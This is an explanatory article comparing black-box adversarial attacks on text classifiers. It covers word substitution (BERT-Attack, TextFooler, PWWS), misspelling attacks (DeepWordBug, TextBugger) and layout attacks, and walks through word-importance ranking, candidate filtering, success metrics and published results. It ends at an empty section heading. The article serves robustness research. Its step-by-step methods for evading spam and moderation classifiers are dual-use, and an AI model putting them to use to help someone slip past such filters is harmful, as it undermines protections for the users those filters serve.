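# Comparing word-level, character-level and layout attacks on text classifiers, and how transferability changes the ranking

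## What an attack on a text classifier is and how its strength is counted

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, websites use them to flag abusive comments, and companies use them to sort favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. For each text, the program computes a score for every label and chooses the label with the highest score. The scores usually add up to 1. For example, a film review might score 0.97 for positive and 0.03 for negative, so the program would label it positive.

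An attack changes a text so that the classifier gives the wrong label while people still read the text correctly. Spammers began evading spam filters this way nearly twenty years before *TCAB* (2022), a large benchmark of attacked texts. Much of the later research borrowed ideas from work on images, where a change can be too faint for anyone to see. Changes to text are rarely invisible, since a reader can notice almost any new word or letter. Attackers therefore settle for keeping the text similar in some chosen respect, which differs from attack to attack.

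A word substitution attack replaces whole words with other real words while roughly preserving the meaning. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labelled it negative with 100% confidence after "spotless" replaced "perfect". A character-level attack edits letters inside a word while keeping the word's look. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), for example, lists "folish" for "foolish" as one of its edits, although its attack can also swap in a near-synonym. A layout attack keeps every letter but changes where the letters appear. *VertAttack* (Rusert, 2024), for example, writes chosen words vertically, one letter to a line.

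### From text to tokens

A classifier computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into units, called tokens, and looks each one up in a fixed list. Each entry in the list has its own row of numbers, called a vector, and the classifier uses only those vectors. The damage an edit does depends a good deal on what the units are.

Many older classifiers look up whole words in a fixed list. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) that such a list often has no more than 50,000 entries, while the alphabet allows about 8 billion seven-letter strings. The classifier treats anything missing from the list as the same "unknown" word. Changing one letter of "terrible" is therefore enough to make it "unknown", and the classifier cannot tell it from a misspelled "wonderful".

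Other classifiers take single characters as their units and need no "unknown" entry for a misspelling, but they are still vulnerable. With up to 30 character edits per text, Gao and colleagues cut a word-based network's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, and a character-based network's by 48%.

Sub-word tokenizers fall between word-level and character-level ones. They keep common words whole and cut rare ones into pieces, so they usually split a misspelled word into several fragments, and the classifier has to work from those.

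Much of the published work on these attacks uses BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, three models with sub-word tokenizers. BERT is a neural network that learned general language patterns by filling in hidden words in a very large body of text. Its base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers). ALBERT is a smaller variant that shares one set of parameters across its layers. RoBERTa has BERT's design but a different initial training procedure, and it tends to classify more accurately. Engineers can turn any of the three into a review classifier by training it further on labelled reviews. All three date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than current language models.

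### What the attacker has to work with

The attacks compared here assume black-box access, meaning that the attacker can submit any text and see the label and scores, but knows nothing about the model's design, parameters or training data. An attacker with white-box access has all of that and can calculate directly how the score responds to each word. Gao and colleagues consider the black-box case more realistic, because companies run their classifiers on their own servers and let customers send in texts. Access to the scores still helps the attacker considerably, since a service that returned only labels would withhold most of the information that guides these attacks.

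The source model is the model whose scores guide the attack, and the target model is the one the attacker wants to fool. Most papers use same-model attacks, in which one model is both source and target. Rusert objects that websites rarely share the exact classifier they use for moderation. An attacker may therefore have to use a transfer attack, preparing texts with one model and trying them on another.

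### The greedy loop

Trying every possible change is out of the question. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, as Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count them. For a review of 20 words with 48 candidates for each word, that is more than 10^33. BERT-Attack (a word substitution attack), TextBugger and VertAttack all take the same shortcut, a greedy search that deals with one word at a time:

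1. Submit the original text and note the score of the correct label.
2. Take out each word in turn, submit what is left, and note how far the score falls.
3. Change the word whose absence caused the largest fall, and submit the changed text.
4. Stop if the label has flipped. Otherwise go on to the next most important word.

The fall in step 2 is the word importance score. Write p(x) for the score that the source model gives to the correct label of text x. The importance of word w is then

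I(w) = p(x) − p(x without w).

Attacks differ in how they score a word's importance. TextBugger and VertAttack delete the word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces it with a mask token and compares the model's raw outputs, before they are converted into probabilities. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word substitution attack that gives extra weight to any word whose deletion flips the label, by adding the rise in the wrong label's score.

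For example, a classifier might correctly label the review "a charming and often funny film" as positive, with a score of 0.95. The scores in this example are invented.

| Word removed | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| charming | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| and | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| often | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| funny | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The attacker starts with "charming". Suppose misspelling it as "charmnig" lowers the positive score to 0.66. The label is still positive, so the attacker moves on to "funny", and changing it to "fnuny" lowers the score to 0.38. The negative label now scores 0.62, so the attack ends after nine queries: one for the original, six for the removals and two for the altered versions.

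BERT-Attack and TextBugger rank the words once and work down the list (TextBugger ranks the sentences of a longer text first). VertAttack rescores the remaining words after every change. In the example, that would take five more queries, but the ranking would reflect the changes already made. Real attacks also try several replacements for each word, and each trial is another query. On Yelp business reviews averaging 157 words, BERT-Attack needed 273 queries per text.

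Ranking words by importance before changing them is popular, but how much it helps is not well settled. In the TextBugger paper's test on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of short film reviews labelled positive or negative, TextBugger had white-box access and fooled three models 80% to 93% of the time, while changing a random tenth of the words fooled them about 2% of the time. In the BERT-Attack paper's test on sentence pairs, the attack left the model with 7.9% accuracy when it changed the most important words first, 20.2% when it took words in random order and 27.2% when it began with the least important.

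Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they attacked BERT on Rotten Tomatoes. With synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, ranking words by deletion fooled the model in 54.0% of attempts and random order in 53.4%. With two other sources of substitutes, the figures were 53.6% against 48.8%, and 17.0% against 17.6%. Their random-order attack still used the most damaging substitute for each word and could continue through the whole text, so the order may matter little in a 20-word review, where the attack soon reaches every word. Order should matter more when a limit on the number of changed words stops the attack early, as in BERT-Attack.

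The importance score measures how much the model depends on a word, but the attacker wants to know how far an available change will move the result. One ranking that Yoo and colleagues tested multiplies a word's importance by the effect of its best substitute. With the same set of substitutes, this ranking raised success from 53.6% to 73.6%, but it also raised the average number of queries from 59 to 205.

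### After-attack accuracy and success rate

Papers report an attack's strength in two main ways. After-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the target model still labels correctly under attack. Success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack changes. A stronger attack produces a lower after-attack accuracy and a higher success rate.

TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before any attack, so the program attacked only the other 157. It changed the classifier's prediction on 128 of those, a success rate of 81.5%. The classifier still got 29 of the 200 reviews right, so its accuracy after the attack was 14.5%.

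If A is the accuracy before the attack and B the accuracy after it, then

success rate = (A − B) / A.

Rusert ran BERT-Attack on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews with BERT as both source and target, and accuracy fell from 85.4% to 22.9%. Dividing the drop of 62.5 percentage points by the original 85.4% gives a success rate of about 73%. The attacked model did considerably worse than random guessing between two labels, which would give around 50% accuracy.

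These figures are easy to mix up when comparing papers. The 68% reported by Gao and colleagues is a drop relative to the original accuracy, so it amounts to a success rate. Rusert reports the drop in percentage points. For VertAttack on news articles, the average same-model drop is 83 points, from about 94% to 11%, which is a relative drop of 88%.

The conversion is exact only if every text that the target model got wrong at the start stays wrong. A same-model attack ensures this by skipping those texts. In a transfer attack, a change that fooled the source model may happen to correct the target model's wrong answer. The fall in accuracy then gives the net effect, and the attack may have overturned a somewhat larger share of correct answers than the conversion gives.

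Neither number measures how much the attacker altered the text, so Jin and colleagues also report the percentage of words changed, the number of queries and a computed similarity between the old and new sentences. These figures can distinguish attacks that reduce accuracy to similar levels. On news articles, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 10.6% by changing 15.4% of the words, while TextFooler reduced it to 12.5% by changing 22.0%. Most attacks also work under a perturbation limit, a cap on how much they may change the text.

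### The TextAttack library

Researchers now run many of these comparisons with TextAttack, an open-source Python library. Morris and colleagues built it because each attack came with its own code, data and models, which made published results hard to compare. The library assembles every attack from four parts: a goal (usually a flipped label), a set of limits, a way of changing the text, and a search method such as the greedy loop. A user can run a ready-made attack, or "recipe", on a ready-trained classifier with one command. The library had 16 recipes in 2020 and now lists 24. Its developers released version 0.3.11 in August 2026. Rusert took his classifiers from the library and used its recipes for BERT-Attack and TextBugger.

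A recipe can differ from the attack it is named after. The TextBugger recipe that Morris and colleagues published measures the importance of words by replacing them with an "unknown" token, whereas the original deletes them, and it omits the original's step for ranking sentences. Success rates can also differ. The original paper on DeepWordBug, the character-level attack of Gao and colleagues, reported a success rate of 72.5% for one model and dataset, while the library's version reached 83.4% with the library's own trained model.

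The attacks differ more in their limits than in their loops. In the 2020 recipes, BERT-Attack may change up to 40% of the words and must keep a sentence similarity of only 0.2. TextBugger has no cap on words but must keep a similarity of 0.8, on a slightly different scale. DeepWordBug may make 30 character edits, which is enough to alter nearly every word of a typical Rotten Tomatoes review. VertAttack, which Rusert ran with his own code, has no cap on words, and some of its texts end up entirely vertical. TextAttack's developers advise against comparing unmodified recipes, since a higher success rate may only reflect a looser limit. The same caution applies to any ranking that compares VertAttack with BERT-Attack and TextBugger.

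## Replacing words: BERT-Attack and its relatives

BERT-Attack takes its replacement words from a copy of BERT that is separate from the source model and has not been trained as a classifier. Li and colleagues wanted to use BERT to attack classifiers built from BERT, but the method works on any classifier that returns scores.

Word substitution was already an established attack in 2020. Earlier versions took replacements from synonym dictionaries or lists of similar words, neither of which accounts for the rest of the sentence. Li and colleagues expected a language model to produce more fluent replacements because its predictions depend on the words on both sides of the one being replaced.

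### The steps of the attack

In BERT-Attack, the attacker masks each word in turn to rank the words by importance, then considers replacing only the top-ranked ones. The paper does not mention the 40% limit on changed words, which TextAttack's developers got from correspondence with the paper's author. The author calls the limit trivial because most attacks need only a few changes, and it mainly saves queries on very hard texts.

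Next, the attacker feeds the original text to plain BERT with no word hidden. BERT's output layer ranks the whole vocabulary at every position, hidden or not. The attacker keeps the K most probable entries for each position, where K was 48 in the original experiments.

Li and colleagues leave the word to be replaced visible to BERT for two reasons. If the attacker hides "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well, and nothing in the input favours words related to cats. With "cat" still in place, the prediction depends partly on it. Hiding words would also require a new run of BERT for each one, while a single run on the full text covers every position. The drawback of a single run is that the candidates for a later word still come from the original text, even after the attacker has changed its neighbours.

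The attacker then removes stop words (very common words such as "the") from each list. For sentiment classifiers, the attacker also uses a synonym resource to remove antonyms, because "good" and "bad" fit many of the same sentences and BERT does not reliably distinguish them.

Finally, the attacker puts the remaining candidates into the text one at a time and submits each version to the classifier. The attack ends at the first candidate that flips the label. If none does, the attacker keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

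The earlier review, "a charming and often funny film", scores 0.95 for positive, and "charming" ranks first. Suppose BERT's list for that position includes the five words below. The candidates and scores are invented.

| Candidate for "charming" | Outcome | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| lovely | tried | 0.94 |
| the | removed as a stop word | – |
| sweet | tried | 0.91 |
| dull | removed as an antonym | – |
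| quirky | tried and kept | 0.74 |

No candidate flips the label, so "quirky" stays and the attacker moves on to "funny". Replacing it with "humorous" gives 0.72, "amusing" gives 0.67, and "silly" gives 0.41, which is low enough to make the label negative. The attack used 13 queries: one for the original, six for the ranking and six for candidates. It changed two of the six words, the most that a 40% limit allows. The result, "a quirky and often silly film", is good English but fainter praise than the original.

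Words that BERT's tokenizer splits into pieces need another step, because BERT predicts a replacement for each piece rather than for the whole word. The attacker lists every combination of the top K predictions for the pieces. With K at 48, a two-piece word has 2,304 combinations and a three-piece word has 110,592. The attacker then keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a sequence is under a language model.

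For a sequence of n pieces with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual formula is

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Two pieces with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 have a perplexity of 10, while two pieces with probabilities of 0.2 each have a perplexity of 5. The second pair ranks higher because its perplexity is lower, even though the first contains the most probable piece. Scoring the pieces together matters because pieces that are likely on their own may not form a word.

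Some of the replacements in the paper are very small. In one film review, the attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", and the label went from positive to negative. In a complaint about a television adaptation, it replaced "story" with "plot", and the label went from negative to positive.

### Results against BERT classifiers

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts per task, using the same test sets that Jin and colleagues used for TextFooler. The table gives their results for both attacks on BERT-based classifiers. Yelp contains business reviews, IMDB contains film reviews, AG News contains short news items on four topics, and the last dataset contains real and fake news articles.

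| Dataset (average words) | Accuracy before | BERT-Attack: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries | TextFooler: accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (157) | 95.6% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| IMDB (215) | 90.9% | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| AG News (43) | 94.2% | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news (885) | 97.8% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 1,558 | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

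On the first three datasets, the two attacks leave the classifier with accuracies about two percentage points apart. BERT-Attack's main advantage is that it needs fewer word changes and queries. In an average Yelp review, it changed about 6 words where TextFooler changed about 20, and it made little more than a third as many queries. It also took 16 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 42 for TextFooler. The Yelp comparison is slightly uncertain because Jin and colleagues' own results table starts from an accuracy of 97.0% and lists 13.9% of words changed and 827 queries.

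BERT-Attack was less dominant on very short texts. In SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, TextFooler cut accuracy to 4.0% by changing the second sentence, which averages 8 words, while BERT-Attack cut it only to 7.4%. BERT-Attack did better on the first sentence, which averages 18 words, cutting accuracy to 16.1% compared with TextFooler's 20.8%. Li and colleagues suggest that context gives less guidance in extremely short texts and that attackers could add ordinary synonym replacement there.

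The attack also worked on models other than the 12-layer BERT. On Yelp, it reduced the accuracy of an older word-based network from 96.0% to 1.1% and that of a larger BERT from 97.9% to 8.2%. In all of these results, the altered texts were tested on the same model they were made against. Texts made against one review classifier reduced the accuracy of others far less.

Several experiments changed one part of the method at a time. When the attacker skipped words that BERT splits into pieces, accuracy ended at 7.1% instead of 5.1% on Yelp, and at 14.7% instead of 11.9% on MNLI, a broader test with sentence pairs. Attacking these words too therefore helps a little, but adds about two seconds per IMDB review.

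The order in which the attack replaced words mattered more. On MNLI, starting with the least important words left the classifier with higher accuracy, even though the attack changed 15.0% of the words instead of 8.8%. Jin and colleagues ran a stricter test with TextFooler, choosing words at random while holding the share of changed words constant. Random selection left accuracy at 68.3% on Rotten Tomatoes and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% when the words were ranked. Ranking therefore mattered far more here than in Yoo and colleagues' test, where the attack could continue through the whole review.

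Raising K makes BERT-Attack succeed more often, because the attacker has more words to try. However, implementations of BERT-Attack use different values of K. The TextAttack library now tries 8 candidates per word by default, because 48 made the attack very slow. The OpenAttack library defaults to 36 and leaves the antonym filter off.

TextAttack's version also differs in its similarity limit, applying a fixed threshold of 0.2 during the search. The author told TextAttack's developers that the original experiments filtered out dissimilar texts after the attack, with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI. A later paper's score for "BERT-Attack" may therefore come from a weaker or a more permissive attack than the one Li and colleagues tested.

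### Where the replacement words come from

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. PWWS also swaps names of people, places and organisations. For example, it can replace a place name in a business story with the most frequent place name that never occurs in the dataset's business stories.

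PWWS chooses the replacement for each word before it decides on an order. For word w, the attacker tries every synonym and notes ΔP(w), the largest fall in the correct label's score. The attacker also replaces w with an "unknown" token and notes the fall S(w), which serves as the word importance score. The ranking combines the two:

H(w) = softmax(S)(w) × ΔP(w).

The softmax function turns the importance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word ranks high only if the classifier depends on it and a damaging synonym exists. This ranking did well in Yoo and colleagues' comparison, but it needed extra queries.

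Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on types of networks that were common before BERT. On IMDB, it cut one network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while changing 3.81% of the words. With the same synonyms ranked by importance alone, accuracy fell to 9.64%, and the attack changed 14.38% of the words. PWWS did much less damage to topic classifiers. On AG News, a network of the same type still had 56.72% accuracy under attack.

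TextFooler uses word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Ordinary word vectors put "good" near "bad" because they occur in similar sentences. TextFooler's vectors are adjusted by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Jin and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They take up to 50 of the original word's nearest neighbours with a similarity above 0.7 and keep those with the same part of speech.

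A second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and TextFooler discards replacements that put the two vectors too far apart. If several remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler uses the one with the highest sentence similarity, while BERT-Attack stops at the first success. Removing the sentence check lowered the classifier's after-attack accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the replacements got worse. In "their computer animated faces are very expressive", TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was on and with "diction" when it was off.

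A dictionary gives real synonyms, but only a few, and many belong to another sense of the word. Word vectors give a longer list, also chosen without regard to context. A masked language model such as BERT can give any number of words that fit the sentence, though they may not be synonyms.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News, collected 30 candidates for each from these three sources, and used WordNet to classify the candidates. The table gives the average number of each type.

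| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word visible | BERT, word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| None of these | 27.22 | 27.99 | 28.93 |

Leaving the word visible produces more synonyms, as Li and colleagues had argued, but still only about one in the right sense for every seven words attacked. Chiang and Lee list BERT-Attack among the methods that hide the word, but the original paper describes leaving it visible, so the middle column is the relevant one. Some of the words in the last row may be acceptable replacements that WordNet does not list as synonyms. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate them, though they describe most of the examples as unrelated words.

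PWWS, the dictionary-based attack, also has this problem. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News and found that only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend", which is right, but also "urge", which belongs to the sense used in "the agent recommends not to travel".

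### Words that fit the sentence but not the meaning

The main objection to BERT-Attack is that a replacement word can fit a sentence perfectly and still change its meaning. Li and colleagues concede that their candidates are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant words. They also reported that raising K barely affected the similarity between the old and new sentences, and took this as evidence that all the candidates were reasonable. That inference depends on whether the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity score drops when a replacement is bad.

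Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores often fail to detect replacements that change a text's meaning. When they replaced up to ten words per text with random common words, the average similarity stayed above roughly 0.80. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. Attacks commonly set their similarity threshold around 0.85 or lower, so many meaningless replacements would pass. TextAttack's threshold for BERT-Attack is much lower, at 0.2.

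Requiring each replacement to be similar to the original word is more demanding. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) ran four attacks on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, limiting the Yelp reviews to those under 80 words. They then required each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word, measured with counter-fitted vectors. BAE, the fourth attack, also takes candidates from BERT but requires a very high sentence similarity.

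| Attack | AG News: success rate | With word limit | Yelp: success rate | With word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | already has one | 90.47% | already has one |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

Most of BERT-Attack's success on AG News, and nearly half of it on Yelp, depended on words that the limit excludes. Raters in a study by Hauser and colleagues also tended to disagree that single replacements preserved the meaning. The gap between BERT-Attack and BAE suggests that the limits affect the success rate at least as much as the source of words does.

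TextFooler looks strongest once the other attacks must also keep each replacement word above a minimum similarity to the original, but this test is biased towards TextFooler. Similarity is measured with the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses to find its candidates, so nearly all of them can pass, while a good replacement from BERT may fail because its vector is too far from the original word's. Hauser and colleagues also ran TextFooler with a minimum similarity of 0.5, looser than the 0.7 in the original TextFooler paper.

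Word vectors catch some kinds of bad replacement much better than others. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each kind, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, so a stricter similarity limit tends to favour changes like "recommend" to "recommends". Grammar checkers do not reliably remove these changes. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into correct AG News texts, the checker LanguageTool reported fewer than one error per text.

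Later attacks try to control meaning during the search. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes small changes to the vectors inside a local copy of BERT rather than to the words. The changes add up until BERT's word-predicting layer turns the altered vectors into a different word. The attacker submits a new version to the target only if it is more similar to the original than earlier versions were, and rejects antonyms listed in WordNet. The search needs full access to the local model but only the final label from the target.

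Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) combine masked language models with HowNet, a thesaurus that describes words by their basic units of meaning. Their method randomly proposes how many words to change, which ones, and what to replace them with, and it heavily penalizes lost meaning. A further step restores original words that the attack can succeed without changing. In their example, replacing "because" with "as" flips the classification of "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers" to positive. PWWS changes three words in the same sentence, including "not" to "really", and still fails to flip it.

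Both methods still measure similarity with automatic tools. They can reduce needless changes, but a tool that gives antonyms and synonyms similar scores cannot guarantee that the text keeps its meaning.

### Word substitution in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses the basic method of ranking words and then replacing them. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, describes TextFooler and BAE as standard baselines and applies the method to Bangla. In *Breaking BERT*, Subedi, Shah and colleagues (2025) adapt TextFooler to tweets. They first deal with slang and misspellings, then rank words by gradients, which white-box access lets them compute directly.

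Word-level attacks usually rank words by importance using one query to the classifier per word, so long texts require many queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) proposes two ways of finding the important words with fewer queries and tests them with replacements from both WordNet and a masked language model.

*LBA* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the service returns only the predicted label and the attacker can make only a fixed number of queries. BERT-Attack cannot rank words in this case because it has no scores to compare. LBA samples synonym replacements, guided by the attacker's prior knowledge and the results of earlier queries. It looks for text that changes the label while staying as fluent and as close to the original as possible.

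Attacks can also take their scores from sources other than the target's output layer. *SEP-Attack* (2026) uses a group of substitute models to choose synonyms for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and counts an attack as successful if any of several altered texts fools the target. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adapts TextFooler to large language models by replacing the classifier's probability with the confidence stated in the model's answer.

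These newer attacks differ from BERT-Attack mainly in how they find important words and how much information they get from each query. Most take their replacements from synonym lists, so they can still replace a word that has several senses with a synonym for the wrong one.

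## Misspelling words: DeepWordBug and TextBugger

A misspelled word seldom misleads readers, because they can usually tell which word the writer meant. Misspellings are also easy to produce, since an attacker needs no thesaurus or language model to turn "computer" into "compter".

### DeepWordBug

DeepWordBug ranks the words of a text and misspells the highest-ranked ones. Gao and colleagues proposed four ways of ranking, three of them suited to recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. The table shows how each would score "funny" in "a charming and often funny film", where p is the source model's score for the correct label. The last two columns give the share of original accuracy that two networks lost, averaged over eight datasets, when the attack could make up to 30 character edits per text.

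| Scoring function | Score of "funny" | Word-based network | Character-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | p(full review) − p(full review with "unknown" for "funny") | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head | p(a charming and often funny) − p(a charming and often) | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail | p(funny film) − p(film) | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined | head score + λ × tail score | 64.4% | 30.4% |
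| Random choice | none | 6.8% | 11.0% |

The head score ignores everything after the word, and the tail score ignores everything before it. The combined score adds the two, with a weight λ that the attacker sets. The tail score was the most effective against the word-based network. Against the character-based network, where the attacker scores single characters, the head score was no better than random choice. Only Replace-1 worked well on both networks.

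The attacker then makes one of four edits to each chosen word. "Computer" becomes "Comptuer" by swapping two neighbouring letters, "Computnr" by substituting a random letter, "Compter" by deleting one, or "Comnputer" by inserting one. The attacker picks the type of edit in advance and does not test alternatives, so all the queries are used to rank the words. The published algorithm does not check whether the label has flipped, and edits words in ranked order until it reaches its edit limit.

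DeepWordBug limits its edits by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. A swap counts as two edits, so a limit of 30 allows 30 deletions but only 15 swaps. Thirty single-letter edits misspell about 16% of the words in an average email from the Enron spam dataset, but nearly three-quarters of the words in an average AG News item. DeepWordBug's best result on AG News, a fall in accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, therefore comes from heavily misspelled text.

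### TextBugger

Li and colleagues (not the team behind BERT-Attack) designed TextBugger to test several edits for each word and keep the most damaging one. With black-box access, the attack runs as follows:

1. Split the text into sentences and submit each one alone. Drop any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text, and rank the rest by the classifier's confidence.
2. Take the top sentence and rank its words by importance score.
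3. Make five altered versions of the top word, submit each, and keep the one that lowers the correct label's score the most.
4. Compare the new text with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder. The attack fails if the similarity is 0.8 or less, and succeeds if the label has flipped. Otherwise, continue with the next word, and then with the next sentence.

The first step saves queries on long reviews, where most sentences report facts and only a few express the opinion. It makes little difference on Rotten Tomatoes, where most reviews are a single sentence.

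| Edit | Rule | "foolish" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | put a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Delete | remove a letter other than the first or last | folish |
| Swap | exchange two neighbouring letters, leaving the first and last alone | fooilsh |
| Substitute character | use a lookalike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Substitute word | use one of the five nearest words in a set of word vectors | silly |

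TextBugger's rules are not entirely consistent. Li and colleagues say they insert spaces only into words of fewer than six letters, because a longer word might split into two real ones, but their example, "foolish", has seven letters.

TextBugger is thus a mixed attack, with four edits that change letters and a fifth that replaces the whole word. The fifth uses ordinary GloVe word vectors, without the counter-fitting that TextFooler relies on. Some of its replacements differ only slightly from the original, such as "No" for "no" and "cliche" for "cliches". Word replacement was the least used edit in attacks on detectors of abusive comments. On IMDB film reviews, word replacement and deletion were both less common than the other three edits. Li and colleagues explain that a replacement has to be close in meaning to the original word and also change the classifier's score a lot, which few words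 do.

Because most of TextBugger's edits change letters, many researchers treat it as a character-level attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) and *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) all group it with DeepWordBug. *SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) borrows its method of making typos but also cites it among the methods that use word vectors to find synonyms. The label matters when a classifier has a spelling corrector, since a correctly spelled replacement contains no error for the corrector to fix.

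### What a typo does to the tokens

Suppose someone types "robustness" with an extra "s" at the end. The BERT pieces in the last column come from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020). The middle column assumes a word list that contains both correct words.

| Word in the text | Word-list model | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| robustness | its own entry | robust + ness |
| robustnesss | "unknown" | robust + ness + s |
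| inspird (for "inspire") | "unknown" | ins + pi + rd |

Gao and colleagues found little difference between their four edits, except that swaps change more characters, because a word-list model treats all misspellings alike. Networks with word lists of 5,000 to 20,000 entries were about equally vulnerable.

The "unknown" entry may also bias the classifier towards one label. In the Enron dataset, 70% of "unknown" tokens occur in spam, so misspelling words works better for making a genuine email look like spam than for the spammer's goal of making spam look genuine.

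How much of a word's meaning survives a typo depends on where the typo falls. When "robustness" gains an extra "s", BERT still receives the pieces "robust" and "ness", which preserve most of the meaning. But "inspird" is split into pieces unrelated to "inspire".

The damage also depends on which word the attacker picks. Sun and colleagues put one typo into each sentence of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences, and used gradients to find the words that mattered most to BERT. A typo in the most important word cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, compared with 86.1% for a random word and 91.7% for the least important word. With more typos, the targeted attack levelled off at 53.0% because it kept choosing words it had already misspelled, and random choice did more damage from the seventh typo on.

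In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) found that sub-word and character-based models resisted typos less well than word-list models on the same kind of film-review sentences, even though sub-word and character-based models can use what is left of a misspelled word. Their attacker tried every allowed swap, deletion, insertion and neighbouring-key error until one flipped the label. For a second edit, the attacker kept the most damaging first edit and searched again.

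| Units the model reads | Accuracy before | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Sub-words (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

One edit removed 26% of the word-based network's original accuracy and 49% of BERT's. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs that an attacker can produce. Against the word-based network, the attacker can do little more than turn a word into "unknown". BERT splits each misspelling into different pieces. The leftover pieces help it handle accidental typos, but an attacker can try many misspellings and may find one that does much more harm than "unknown" would.

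This also explains a disagreement about insertions. Sun and colleagues found inserted letters the least harmful of their typos, since "applee" is still tokenized much like "apple". Pruthi and colleagues found insertions the most harmful. One insertion cut BERT's accuracy to 46.2%, compared with 64.1% for one swap. Sun and colleagues allowed only errors that are likely on a keyboard, while Pruthi and colleagues tried inserting letters throughout the inside of each word.

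Typos can look weak when the search is narrower. Wang and colleagues gave an attacker white-box access to a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews but limited it to TextBugger-style typos. The attack succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 91.3% when the attacker chose from words with similar meanings in context. Against an older recurrent network, the two kinds of change did about equally well, at 67.2% and 67.3%.

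### TextBugger against DeepWordBug

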